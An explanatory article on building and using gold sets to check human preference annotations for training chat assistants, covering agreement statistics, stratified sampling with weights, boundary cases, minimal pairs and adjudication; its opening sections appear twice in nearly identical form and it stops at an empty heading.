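# Gold Sets and Edge-Case Slices in Quality Control for Human Preference Annotation

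## Preference annotation and what a gold set is for

In preference annotation, people judge which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use the answers to train chat assistants and other language models, and to test whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgment. Paid annotators make these judgments by following written rules, called the guideline. Annotators make mistakes, and rechecking every judgment would be too expensive, so many developers check annotators against a gold set, a collection of comparisons whose answers careful reviewers have settled in advance. Each comparison in the set is a gold item, and its settled answer is the gold label.

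The worked examples come from an invented project in which a developer building a general-purpose chat assistant needs labels for 50,000 comparisons. Forty annotators judge 1,250 each, so every comparison gets a single label. Everyday requests, such as recipes and cover letters, make up 95% of the total (47,500 comparisons). Another 3% (1,500) ask for medical advice, 1% (500) concern self-harm, and 1% (500) are dual-use requests, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as a question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed.

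Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). OpenAI hired 40 annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the developers of six model families have published about their methods. Chalkidis also found that developers disclose little about how they select and train annotators, so the public evidence on these questions is thin and some of it is old.

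### From prompt to label

In one of the project's medical comparisons, a user writes that he took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago, still has a headache, and wants to know if he can take two more. Response A briefly tells him to wait, because an adult should leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Response B is longer and warmer. It gives the eight-tablet limit correctly but wrongly says he can take two more tablets now. The annotator reads both, applies a guideline under which unsafe medical advice always loses, and records "A is better" as the label.

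Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes what happens next in four steps. Annotators rank responses; the developer combines their judgments if several people saw the same comparison; the combined judgments train a reward model, which gives any response a score; and the developer then fine-tunes the assistant to produce responses that score higher. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

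P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 3 and B at 1, which gives A a predicted probability of 88%. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label, so the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if she chose B by mistake. The mistaken label changes the scores much more, and it shifts them in favor of the dangerous answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. With these methods, bad labels affect the assistant directly.

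Researchers also use labels of this kind to evaluate models. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary to one written by a human. People preferred the summaries from a model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on human-written examples. If annotators reward the same wrong quality in both training and evaluation, the model learns to produce that quality and its score goes up.

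### Four causes of a wrong or disputed label

If the annotator had recorded B in the paracetamol case, she might have been careless, skimming both responses and picking one. Liu and colleagues model a careless annotator as choosing by coin toss. On that model, an annotator who stops paying attention on a fifth of her comparisons gets about a tenth of the clear-cut ones wrong, because half her guesses are right. An annotator can be careless without acting in bad faith. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers from annotation teams, who tended to attribute errors to fatigue or to shortcuts such as scanning for keywords.

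She may also have read every word but not known the four-hour rule. Close reading doesn't help a reader catch a fluent mistake about a subject she has never studied. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data.

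## Preference annotation and what a gold set is for

Preference annotation is the practice of asking people which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use the answers to train chat assistants and other language models, and to test whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgment. Annotators are paid to judge comparisons, following written rules called the guideline. They make mistakes, and developers can't afford to recheck every judgment. Many developers therefore check annotators against a gold set, a collection of comparisons whose answers careful reviewers have settled in advance. Each comparison in the set is a gold item, and its settled answer is the gold label.

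The worked examples use an invented project in which a developer building a general-purpose chat assistant needs labels for 50,000 comparisons. Forty annotators judge 1,250 each, so every comparison gets one label. Everyday requests, such as recipes and cover letters, make up 95% of the comparisons (47,500). Another 3% (1,500) ask for medical advice, 1% (500) concern self-harm, and 1% (500) are dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses, such as a question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed.

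*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 comparisons. OpenAI hired 40 annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the developers of six model families have published about their methods. Chalkidis also found that developers disclose little about how they select and train annotators, so the public evidence on these practices is thin, and some of it is old.

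### From prompt to label

In one of the project's medical comparisons, a user writes that he took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago, still has a headache, and wants to know if he can take two more. Response A is short and tells him to wait, because an adult should leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Response B is longer and warmer. It gives the eight-tablet limit correctly but wrongly concludes that he can take two more tablets now. The annotator reads both, applies a guideline under which unsafe medical advice always loses, and records "A is better" as the label.

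Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes what happens next in four steps. Annotators rank responses; the developer combines their judgments if several people saw the same comparison; the combined judgments train a reward model, which gives any response a score; and the developer then fine-tunes the assistant to produce responses that score higher. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

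P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 3 and B at 1, which gives A a predicted probability of 88%. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label, so the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if she chose B by mistake. The mistaken label therefore changes the scores much more, and in favor of the dangerous answer. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons themselves, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Bad labels then affect the assistant directly.

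The same kind of label is also used to evaluate models. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. People preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for a model ten times its size that had learned only from human-written examples. If annotators reward the wrong quality in both training and evaluation, the model learns that quality and scores higher for it.

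### Four causes of a wrong or disputed label

If the annotator had recorded B in the paracetamol case, she might have been careless, skimming both responses and picking one. Liu and colleagues model a careless annotator as someone tossing a coin. On that model, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of her comparisons gets about a tenth of those with a clear answer wrong, because half her guesses are right. Carelessness need not involve bad faith. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers from annotation teams, who tended to attribute errors to fatigue or to shortcuts such as scanning for keywords.

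She may also have read every word but not known the four-hour rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted one to three factual errors, such as wrong dates or names, in one response of each pair and asked three annotators which response they preferred. The annotators called a tie 18% of the time. When they did choose, they picked the more accurate response 76.83% of the time on average, so nearly a quarter of their choices went to the response with the planted errors. Some of those choices may reflect haste or a taste for other qualities in the response, rather than ignorance of the facts.

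An attentive, well-informed annotator can give the same label because the guideline is unclear. If it asks only for the more "helpful" response, she may take that to mean the kinder one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each will answer consistently, so showing annotators the same comparison twice will not expose the problem.

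The last cause is a real difference of preference. The paracetamol pair cannot illustrate it because one of its answers is unsafe. If both responses instead gave the correct advice, one in two lines and the other with a full explanation, people would still disagree about which was better. More attention or medical knowledge would not resolve the disagreement, and a rule that forced agreement would only hide it. A gold label for such a comparison may have to be a tie or a set of acceptable answers.

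The cause of a disagreement between annotators is not always clear. Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post by a bride who dreads dress shopping because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covers her main worries but adds that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. The guideline ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, but said there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another. The split vote could equally reflect a gap in the guideline or a difference in taste.

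The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Feedback or retraining can help a careless annotator. A medical question that a layperson can't answer needs a specialist or a reference work, and an unclear guideline needs rewriting. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotation managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. This was unfair to the annotators and could not have fixed unclear instructions. Harvey and colleagues use slightly different categories. They add cases where the data contain too little information to decide, and cases where the annotator is the wrong kind of judge, such as an AI system standing in for a person. They have no separate category for lack of knowledge, though one is useful for medical comparisons.

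### What agreement measures

The cheapest check on quality is to give the same comparisons to two annotators and see how often they match. The agreement rate is the number of comparisons on which they give the same label, divided by the number they both judged. Some of those matches are luck, and chance-corrected agreement tries to take the luck out. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

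Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a 100-item example that applies directly to comparisons. Both annotators choose A on 20 items and both choose B on 50, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first annotator chooses A 30% of the time and the second 40%. If they labeled independently at those rates, they would both choose A on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items and both choose B on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so expected agreement is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the annotators achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

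When the developer shuffles the order of the responses, each position should win about half the time, so expected agreement is close to 0.5 and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. Correcting for chance lowers the score more when one answer dominates, as it would if the project also asked annotators to flag unsafe responses. Two annotators checked materials for the benchmark *PairPref* (2026) and agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. The annotators agreed on the common answer, but their near-perfect rate was no evidence that they could recognize the exceptions.

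Neither the agreement rate nor kappa can distinguish the four causes. If neither of two annotators knows the four-hour rule and both like a warm tone, they will agree on response B, and their shared mistake will raise both measures. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event may likewise share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. For example, annotators could easily follow a rule to prefer the longer response and agree on the wrong answer. Low agreement doesn't identify its cause either. Two annotators who toss coins will match half the time, but so may two conscientious annotators who interpret "helpful" differently or prefer different styles.

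### The agreement study of 2020

The most detailed public figures on agreement in early preference work come from Stiennon and colleagues, whose annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and judged some of the comparisons themselves. They estimated that annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time, plus or minus 3 points, across the data used to train the reward model, excluding comparisons on which either side was indifferent. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

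Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Where enough of them had judged the same comparison, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, a modest gain for triple the labeling. If each annotator had an independent 72% chance of being right on every comparison, a majority of three would be right about 81% of the time. The shortfall could come from shared mistakes, a mixture of easy and very hard comparisons, or noise in the researchers' own answers.

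The researchers' own labels were noisy. On the subset they had labeled most heavily, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time, while annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. One expert's quick opinion is therefore a poor gold label. On comparisons the researchers had discussed, their agreement rose to about 95%. But discussion can lead people to defer to each other as well as to understand the comparison better. This is one reason to use adjudication, a procedure that turns several independent judgments into one recorded decision with reasons.

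Later projects report higher agreement. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on close to 80% of 300 samples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used specialists for science, code and languages other than English, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 comparisons. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so it is not directly comparable to a plain agreement rate such as 73%.

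Stiennon and colleagues also found that dropping the annotators with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model, which is a fair objection to spending heavily on quality control. Random mistakes partly cancel in a large dataset, so a developer can tolerate many of them, but mistakes that annotators share do not cancel, and the reward model learns them as if they were preferences. The choice of annotators can also affect the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from ratings of harm, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts, although the new verdicts were not necessarily correct.

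### The uses of a gold set

A gold label gives the developer an answer that does not depend on the annotators under test. The developer first uses gold items for screening: candidates judge a batch before the invented project starts, and those who do well enough are hired. The same items can then be used to train them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends gold tasks for training because the answers already exist, so annotators can see them immediately, though preparing enough varied items takes considerable lead time.

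During the work, the developer can monitor annotators with hidden checks, which are unmarked gold items mixed in with ordinary comparisons. The developer can learn things from the pattern of misses that an agreement rate doesn't show. An annotator who misses easy items of every kind is probably careless, while one who does well on recipes but badly on drug doses probably lacks knowledge. If thirty of the forty annotators miss the same item, the developer should suspect the guideline or the gold label itself. Real differences of preference should surface earlier, when the reviewers can't settle on an answer. Coyne adds that testing annotators against the designers' labels makes sense when their job is to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, but not when the developer hired them to represent the public's own views.

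The remaining use is to measure the quality of the whole dataset. Accuracy on hidden checks gives the developer an estimate of how many of the 50,000 labels are right, provided the gold items resemble the work. Harvey and colleagues heard from annotation teams that unrepresentative gold labels systematically fail to catch problems. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) advises using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, that have certain answers and follow the same distribution as the rest of the data. In the invented project, a hundred such items would include 95 everyday requests, three on medical advice, one on self-harm and one dual-use request. The developer would learn a fair amount about label quality on everyday requests but almost nothing about self-harm, where all 500 labels could be wrong and overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage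 point.

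## Choosing routine and boundary cases for the gold set

A developer who wants to check the quality of self-harm labels has to include more self-harm comparisons in the gold set than random sampling would provide. The developer first defines the population of comparisons, then lists its slices by frequency and by harm, draws routine cases at random within each slice, and finally adds boundary cases deliberately. A developer who starts with memorable hard cases can't work out afterwards what share of the annotation work those cases represent.

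### The population and its slices

The population is every comparison the developer wants to draw conclusions about. In the invented project, it is the 50,000 comparisons awaiting labels, including both prompts and responses. If the developer took gold responses from an older model, those responses might contain cruder mistakes than the ones annotators see in the real work, and accuracy on the gold set would be too high.

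Pathologists who test diagnostic software face a similar problem with tissue images. In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) advise developers to define the population before collecting any test data, and to give examples of what falls inside and outside it. They suggest, for example, taking every case that arrives over a set period, including the awkward ones. For the invented project, the developer has to decide early whether the population includes garbled prompts and pairs of nearly identical responses, and it should include them if annotators will have to judge them.

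The next step is to list the slices. Homeyer and colleagues warn that software with a good average can do much worse on particular subsets, with differences that can exceed 20%, and that large subsets can dominate the overall score. A slice's frequency determines how many of its items a random draw will catch, but the number the developer needs depends on the harm a wrong label could do. A wrong label on a cover letter does little harm, while one on the paracetamol comparison pushes the assistant towards unsafe advice. Medical advice, self-harm and dual-use requests are both uncommon and dangerous to get wrong, so they become the project's high-risk slices. Limericks are also rare, but they can stay with the everyday requests.

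Some comparisons fit two slices. For example, a question about an overdose is both medical and about self-harm. Sampling is simpler if each comparison belongs to only one slice, so the project assigns these cases by priority, with self-harm first, then dual-use, then medical advice. A topic classifier does the initial sorting and will make some mistakes.

### Drawing the routine cases

If the developer drew 600 items at random from the whole project, about 570 would be everyday requests, 18 would ask for medical advice, 6 would concern self-harm and 6 would be dual-use. The self-harm count could easily range from 2 to 11 by chance. With six self-harm items, one wrong answer changes the measured accuracy on them by 17 percentage points. The developer would need to draw 10,000 gold items, a fifth of the project, to expect 100 about self-harm.

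Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a separate random sample from each slice. The project adopts 300 everyday items and 100 for each high-risk slice, and reserves part of each allocation for boundary cases:

| Slice | Comparisons in the project | Expected in 600 random items | Random gold items | Boundary cases | Weight of each random item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday | 47,500 | 570 | 250 | 50 | 190 |
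| Medical advice | 1,500 | 18 | 80 | 20 | 18.75 |
| Self-harm | 500 | 6 | 80 | 20 | 6.25 |
| Dual-use | 500 | 6 | 80 | 20 | 6.25 |
| Total | 50,000 | 600 | 490 | 110 | |

The split between random items and boundary cases is a judgment call. More boundary cases would test the guideline harder but leave fewer random items for estimating accuracy in each slice. The total is a realistic size. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on people's preferences between images, tested annotators against a reference set of 600 image pairs labeled by 20 professional artists.

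Comparisons within each slice have to be drawn at random. If the gold set leaves out comparisons that look messy, or includes only those that passed a quality filter, it can't be used to find the filter's mistakes. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, used a panel of automated judges to decide which attempts at a task had succeeded. To audit the panel, the researchers sampled uniformly from all the attempts it had judged, regardless of verdict, because filtering by verdict would have made the audit circular.

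### Weights for an overall figure

Once the developer has oversampled the rare slices, a plain average over the gold set doesn't represent the project's work as a whole. High-risk slices make up 240 of the 490 random items, or 49%, but only 5% of the work. Sampling weights, each equal to one divided by the item's probability of selection, correct for this. The developer drew 80 of the 500 self-harm comparisons, a 16% chance of selection, so each drawn item represents 6.25 comparisons, while each everyday item represents 190.

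The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the same rule in its *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*. A person's base weight is one divided by their final probability of selection, which is the product of the probabilities of choosing the area, a segment of it, the household and the individual. CDC oversamples groups such as older adults to get more precise estimates for them, and uses the weights to restore each group's true share in the national figures.

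For the gold set, weighted accuracy is the total weight of the items answered correctly, divided by the total weight of all the items. Suppose the developer collects one answer to each random item, and annotators get 240 of the 250 everyday items right, 68 of the 80 medical items, 56 of the 80 self-harm items and 60 of the 80 dual-use items. The plain average is 424 / 490, or 86.5%. The weighted figure is:

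(240 × 190 + 68 × 18.75 + 56 × 6.25 + 60 × 6.25) / 50,000 = 95.2%

The weighted figure is the better estimate of how many of the 50,000 labels are right. But it doesn't show the 30% error rate on self-harm, so the developer also needs the slice results. Oversampling makes the weighted figure slightly less precise, because 250 everyday items now carry 95% of the weight. The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if all 490 items had come from a simple random draw.

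Weights also help when the topic classifier has misfiled an item. Suppose reviewers find that an item drawn as an everyday request is an indirectly worded question about self-harm. The developer can count it in the self-harm results, but its weight must stay at 190 because it had an everyday item's chance of selection. Three such items would suggest that the classifier had missed several hundred self-harm comparisons, perhaps more than it found.

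The 110 boundary cases were picked by hand, so their chances of entering the set are unknown and they get no weights. The developer therefore leaves them out of the overall figure and reports them separately.

### Where to look for boundary cases

The most direct way to find boundary cases is to have several annotators judge the same pilot batch and select the comparisons they disagree on. The hypothetical project pays for only one label per comparison, so collecting three labels on each of 500 comparisons would mean 1,500 extra judgments. Annotators also disagree when one of them is inattentive, so the method also selects easy comparisons that somebody skimmed. It misses comparisons where the annotators all make the same mistake, because they agree on those.

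Designers' judgments of which cases are difficult can't replace a pilot. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark on how companion robots should behave around people, graded scenarios by the tension its designers had built in, but cautioned that these grades are not evidence of human disagreement. It used disagreement in pilot responses to decide where to concentrate annotation, although only three of the pilot respondents were human.

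Reward-model uncertainty is a cheaper way to find boundary cases. A reward model can score all 50,000 pairs, and the developer can inspect those where it gives each response a nearly equal chance of winning. A score gap of 0.2, for example, gives the higher-scoring response a 55% chance. Many of these pairs will be uninteresting, with two good responses that barely differ. The method also makes the gold set depend on which pairs one model is uncertain about, and it misses pairs where that model is confidently wrong. If the model scored the unsafe paracetamol answer much higher than the alternative, the developer would not see that pair.

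Mistakes are likely where a detail in the prompt changes the answer. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) started with four responses in different styles and had language models write a new prompt for each one that made it the right choice. A request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for the terse, formal response, while a request to explain it to teenagers called for the casual one. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A model that often misses what the prompt calls for is unreliable for comparisons that depend on it.

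Unlike disagreement or a score gap, past incidents such as user complaints and failed audits show where real harm has occurred. But they over-represent failures that someone noticed and reported, and the responses may come from a model the developer no longer uses. Homeyer and colleagues warn that retrospective data in general was usually collected for another purpose, so it probably has a selection bias that is hard to correct. Incidents can suggest cases to include, but they should not determine the proportions of the set.

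The developer can also take the guideline one clause at a time, writing one case just inside each clause, one just outside it, and others where it conflicts with another clause. A guideline with 12 clauses has 66 possible pairs, though many will never conflict. This method gives the best coverage of the written rules, but it misses situations that nobody considered when writing them. The developer also spends as much effort on an obscure clause as on one that annotators apply every hour.

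In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) partly got around this by taking conflicts from outside the rulebook. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. The researchers then collected answers from twelve models and looked for requests where the answers diverged.

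Disagreement among models was a useful sign of problems in the rules. Automated judges checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification and flagged all five as violating it on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which the models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions and ambiguities in the specification behind such cases. The percentages are rough because any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, but the method could give the developer a shortlist of clauses to test.

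### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one detail that reverses the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed the idea for testing language models. They start with an ordinary test item, called the pivot, and edit it in small ways that usually change the correct answer. The edited items form a contrast set. A model passes only if it answers every item in the set correctly, a measure they call contrast consistency.

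The following pair comes from the invented project, whose guideline includes this clause: "Include personal details only if the recipient needs them, and do not leave out details the recipient does need." A receptionist at a dental clinic pastes in tomorrow's appointments and asks the assistant to write a message giving the schedule to the hygienist who will treat the patients. Response A lists each patient's time, room, name and allergies. Response B lists only times and rooms. A is better because the hygienist needs to know who she is treating and what they are allergic to.

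The altered prompt is identical except that the message is for the company that cleans the treatment rooms. The responses stay the same. The cleaners need to know when each room is free, but they don't need names or allergies, so B is now better.

Because the responses are the same in both items, anything an annotator likes about A's length or layout is present both times. An annotator who always prefers the fuller answer will get the hygienist right and the cleaners wrong, and one who always prefers caution will do the reverse. If the developer scored the two items separately, both annotators would get 50%, the score expected from guessing. Scoring the items as a pair distinguishes a fixed habit from guessing, because an annotator who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, while one with a fixed habit never does.

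Reviewers have to check that only one relevant thing has changed. If the new recipient were a marketing agency, annotators would also have to consider whether patients had consented to marketing, and a wrong answer would be harder to interpret. A third version, in which the message is for the clinic's bookkeeper, can help locate the boundary. The bookkeeper needs names for the invoices but not allergies, so A reveals too much and B too little, and the clause doesn't settle which fault is worse. Reviewers should discuss that version before anyone uses it to test annotators.

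Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and the models they tested did worse on all of them. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Difficulty alone does not explain these drops, because on four datasets, researchers who had not written the altered items scored just 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, found a similar gap in preference data. They paired similar instructions that called for different responses, such as questions about the primary colors in additive and subtractive color models. People matched instruction to response about 82% of the time, while the reward models the researchers trained did little better than chance.

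Most of the edits took Gardner and colleagues one to three minutes each, although sentence-parsing examples took 15. At those rates, writing all 110 of the project's boundary cases would take between two and 28 hours, not including the time needed to settle the labels. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the dataset's designers list the phenomena they want to test and then write the items themselves. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing, because this biases the items towards that model's quirks.

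Minimal pairs are biased because their writers choose the details they already believe to be important. A real request may depend on something vaguer than a recipient's name. Contrast sets can show that someone has the boundary wrong, but, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, they can't confirm that someone has it right, because no writer can cover every case near the pivot. The project therefore takes pivots from the random sample where it can. The original comparison keeps its weight, and the altered version joins the unweighted boundary cases.

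### Sorting and screening the candidates

These searches will produce more candidates than the project has room for, and the candidates will be difficult for different reasons. The categories in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) are useful for sorting them. The paper's pilot set of 91 prompts, EdgeBench-Pilot, contains 34 cases of structural conflict, 38 of normative disagreement and 19 of epistemic ambiguity.

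Structural conflict occurs when goals that are normally compatible conflict. For example, a clinic's compliance lead wants the fastest way to check whether a contractor's spreadsheet exposed a patient's home address, but the fastest way may involve looking at records she has no authority to open. Normative disagreement occurs when people with a legitimate stake judge the same answer by different values. One prompt concerns an email assistant that can have only one default level of assertiveness, but some users want bold suggestions and others fear for their reputation. Epistemic ambiguity occurs when the assistant lacks information it needs. For example, a user wants to announce a dashboard's "go-live" date, but the timeline gives separate dates for the end of testing, technical access and public launch.

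The categories can overlap, but they are useful because each calls for a different kind of gold label. The clinic case needs a rule about which goal takes priority. The email case may have more than one acceptable answer. In the dashboard case, a response that asks which date the user means should beat one that confidently picks a date. A gold set with only cases like the clinic one would not test whether annotators reward a good clarifying question.

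The screening is also worth copying. Five PhD researchers wrote 50 blueprints, each specifying the type of difficulty, the expected failure and the shortcuts to forbid, and language models turned them into prompts. Of the 100 items in the first draft, 30 came from a set that the researchers had already tested by hand. They kept 45 of the other 70 as written, sent 16 back for revision and dropped 9 that were too obvious, redundant or easy to confuse with an ordinary safety refusal. Bao and colleagues designed the final set to concentrate failures, not to resemble ordinary traffic, so its prompts can suggest boundary cases for the project, but its proportions don't show how often such cases occur.

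Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed borderline cases from *BenchPreS*, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant knows when to apply a user's stored preferences, such as a liking for jokes, and when to leave them out, as in a letter to a tax official. They cut 49 possible situations to 39, excluding those where the right answer might depend on culture or personal relationships, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner. Three of the researchers then labeled each preference independently and discarded the 5.7% on which they did not all agree, which were mostly borderline.

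Removing close cases makes mistakes easier to interpret. When a model puts emojis in a message to a financial adviser, Yoon and colleagues can call it an error without much argument. Their benchmark is still not easy, even with clear labels. GPT-5.2 applied preferences it should have left out 40.95% of the time. But the benchmark can't measure how a model behaves when the answer is close. Other projects can lose more of their samples. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences across text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus.

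In the invented project, a unanimity rule would also make the random sample unrepresentative. If reviewers disagreed about 5.7% of the 490 random items, the rule would remove about 28 of them. The weighted figure would then measure accuracy only on clear comparisons, although annotators would still have to label the unclear ones among the 50,000. The project therefore keeps disputed items in the set, marks them as disputed and sends them to adjudication.

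## Adjudicating, auditing and repairing gold labels

The invented project now has 600 candidate gold items but no settled answers. Two qualified reviewers label each item without seeing each other's answers and write down their reasons and evidence. The developer compares the two records. If they differ, the reviewers discuss the item or an adjudicator decides it. The developer then records the label, the rationale, the guideline version and any dissent.

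### Independent labels and written reasons

A reviewer has to be able to check whatever the label depends on. The project uses pharmacists and doctors for medical advice, mental health clinicians for self-harm, and specialists in the relevant hazard for dual-use requests. People who helped write the guideline can label the everyday items. Annotators who will later be tested on the gold items can't review them, because they would know the answers.

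*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) uses reference answers to 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each patient's records can run to hundreds of documents. Two oncologists from a team of four answered each question from these records without seeing each other's answers. Both finished before the researchers evaluated any AI system, so a plausible machine answer could not sway them.

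Reviewers can also be swayed by an existing label or by a response's position on the screen. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) rechecked labels from three public benchmarks. They hid the original labels and the AI verdicts under study from the reviewer, and used a program to swap the order of some response pairs. The reviewer could pick either response, call both acceptable or neither acceptable, or answer "cannot determine". These extra options matter because a reviewer who must pick A or B will sometimes guess, and a guess is recorded the same way as a considered judgment. The reviewer could consult reference works and run code, but could not ask an AI assistant.

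The order in which reviewers see information matters too. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, studied multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages. One question asked which film, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, had the director who was born first. A model correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, then answered *Please Give*. Someone who saw the wrong answer first might look for a fault in the reasoning, even though the reasoning was sound. Annotators therefore judged each step before they saw the model's final answer, and saw the correct answer only at the end. Following this approach, the project has reviewers check the factual claims in both responses before they choose between them.

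Written reasons can expose problems even when reviewers choose the same label. Before the main annotation, Chu and colleagues had two people screen 1,300 questions for defects such as missing evidence or ambiguous wording. Both screeners rejected 322 questions but gave different main reasons for 67 of them, which a third screener then reviewed. In the project, one reviewer might reject a response because it gives an unsafe dose, and the other because it rambles. Both would record the right label, but the second reviewer would have missed the danger and could choose wrongly when the unsafe response is the concise one.

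### When the majority is wrong

The developer could ask several ordinary annotators instead of paying specialists, and take the most common answer. Extra votes help when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but they make a wrong label more likely on a comparison that misleads most people. If each voter independently has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

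Confident wording can create comparisons of this kind. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They collected four answers per text and took the most common one for each type of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

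The researchers then instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, hid those instructions from the crowdworkers, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive responses. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious responses had more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

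Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues planted responses from a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time. They also marked the planted responses as less factual, even though they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Once they had decided a response was bad, they seem to have found other faults with it.

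Votes are therefore not enough when the right answer depends on facts that the voters don't check. The experiment is limited as evidence about gold labels for comparisons, because the crowdworkers marked errors in single texts instead of choosing between two responses. They were also not specialists, so a vote among pharmacists might do better on drug doses. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. A vote can still settle something easy to see, such as whether a response refuses to answer. Chance-corrected agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.94 on refusals, compared with 0.64 on factual errors.

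### Discussion or a senior adjudicator

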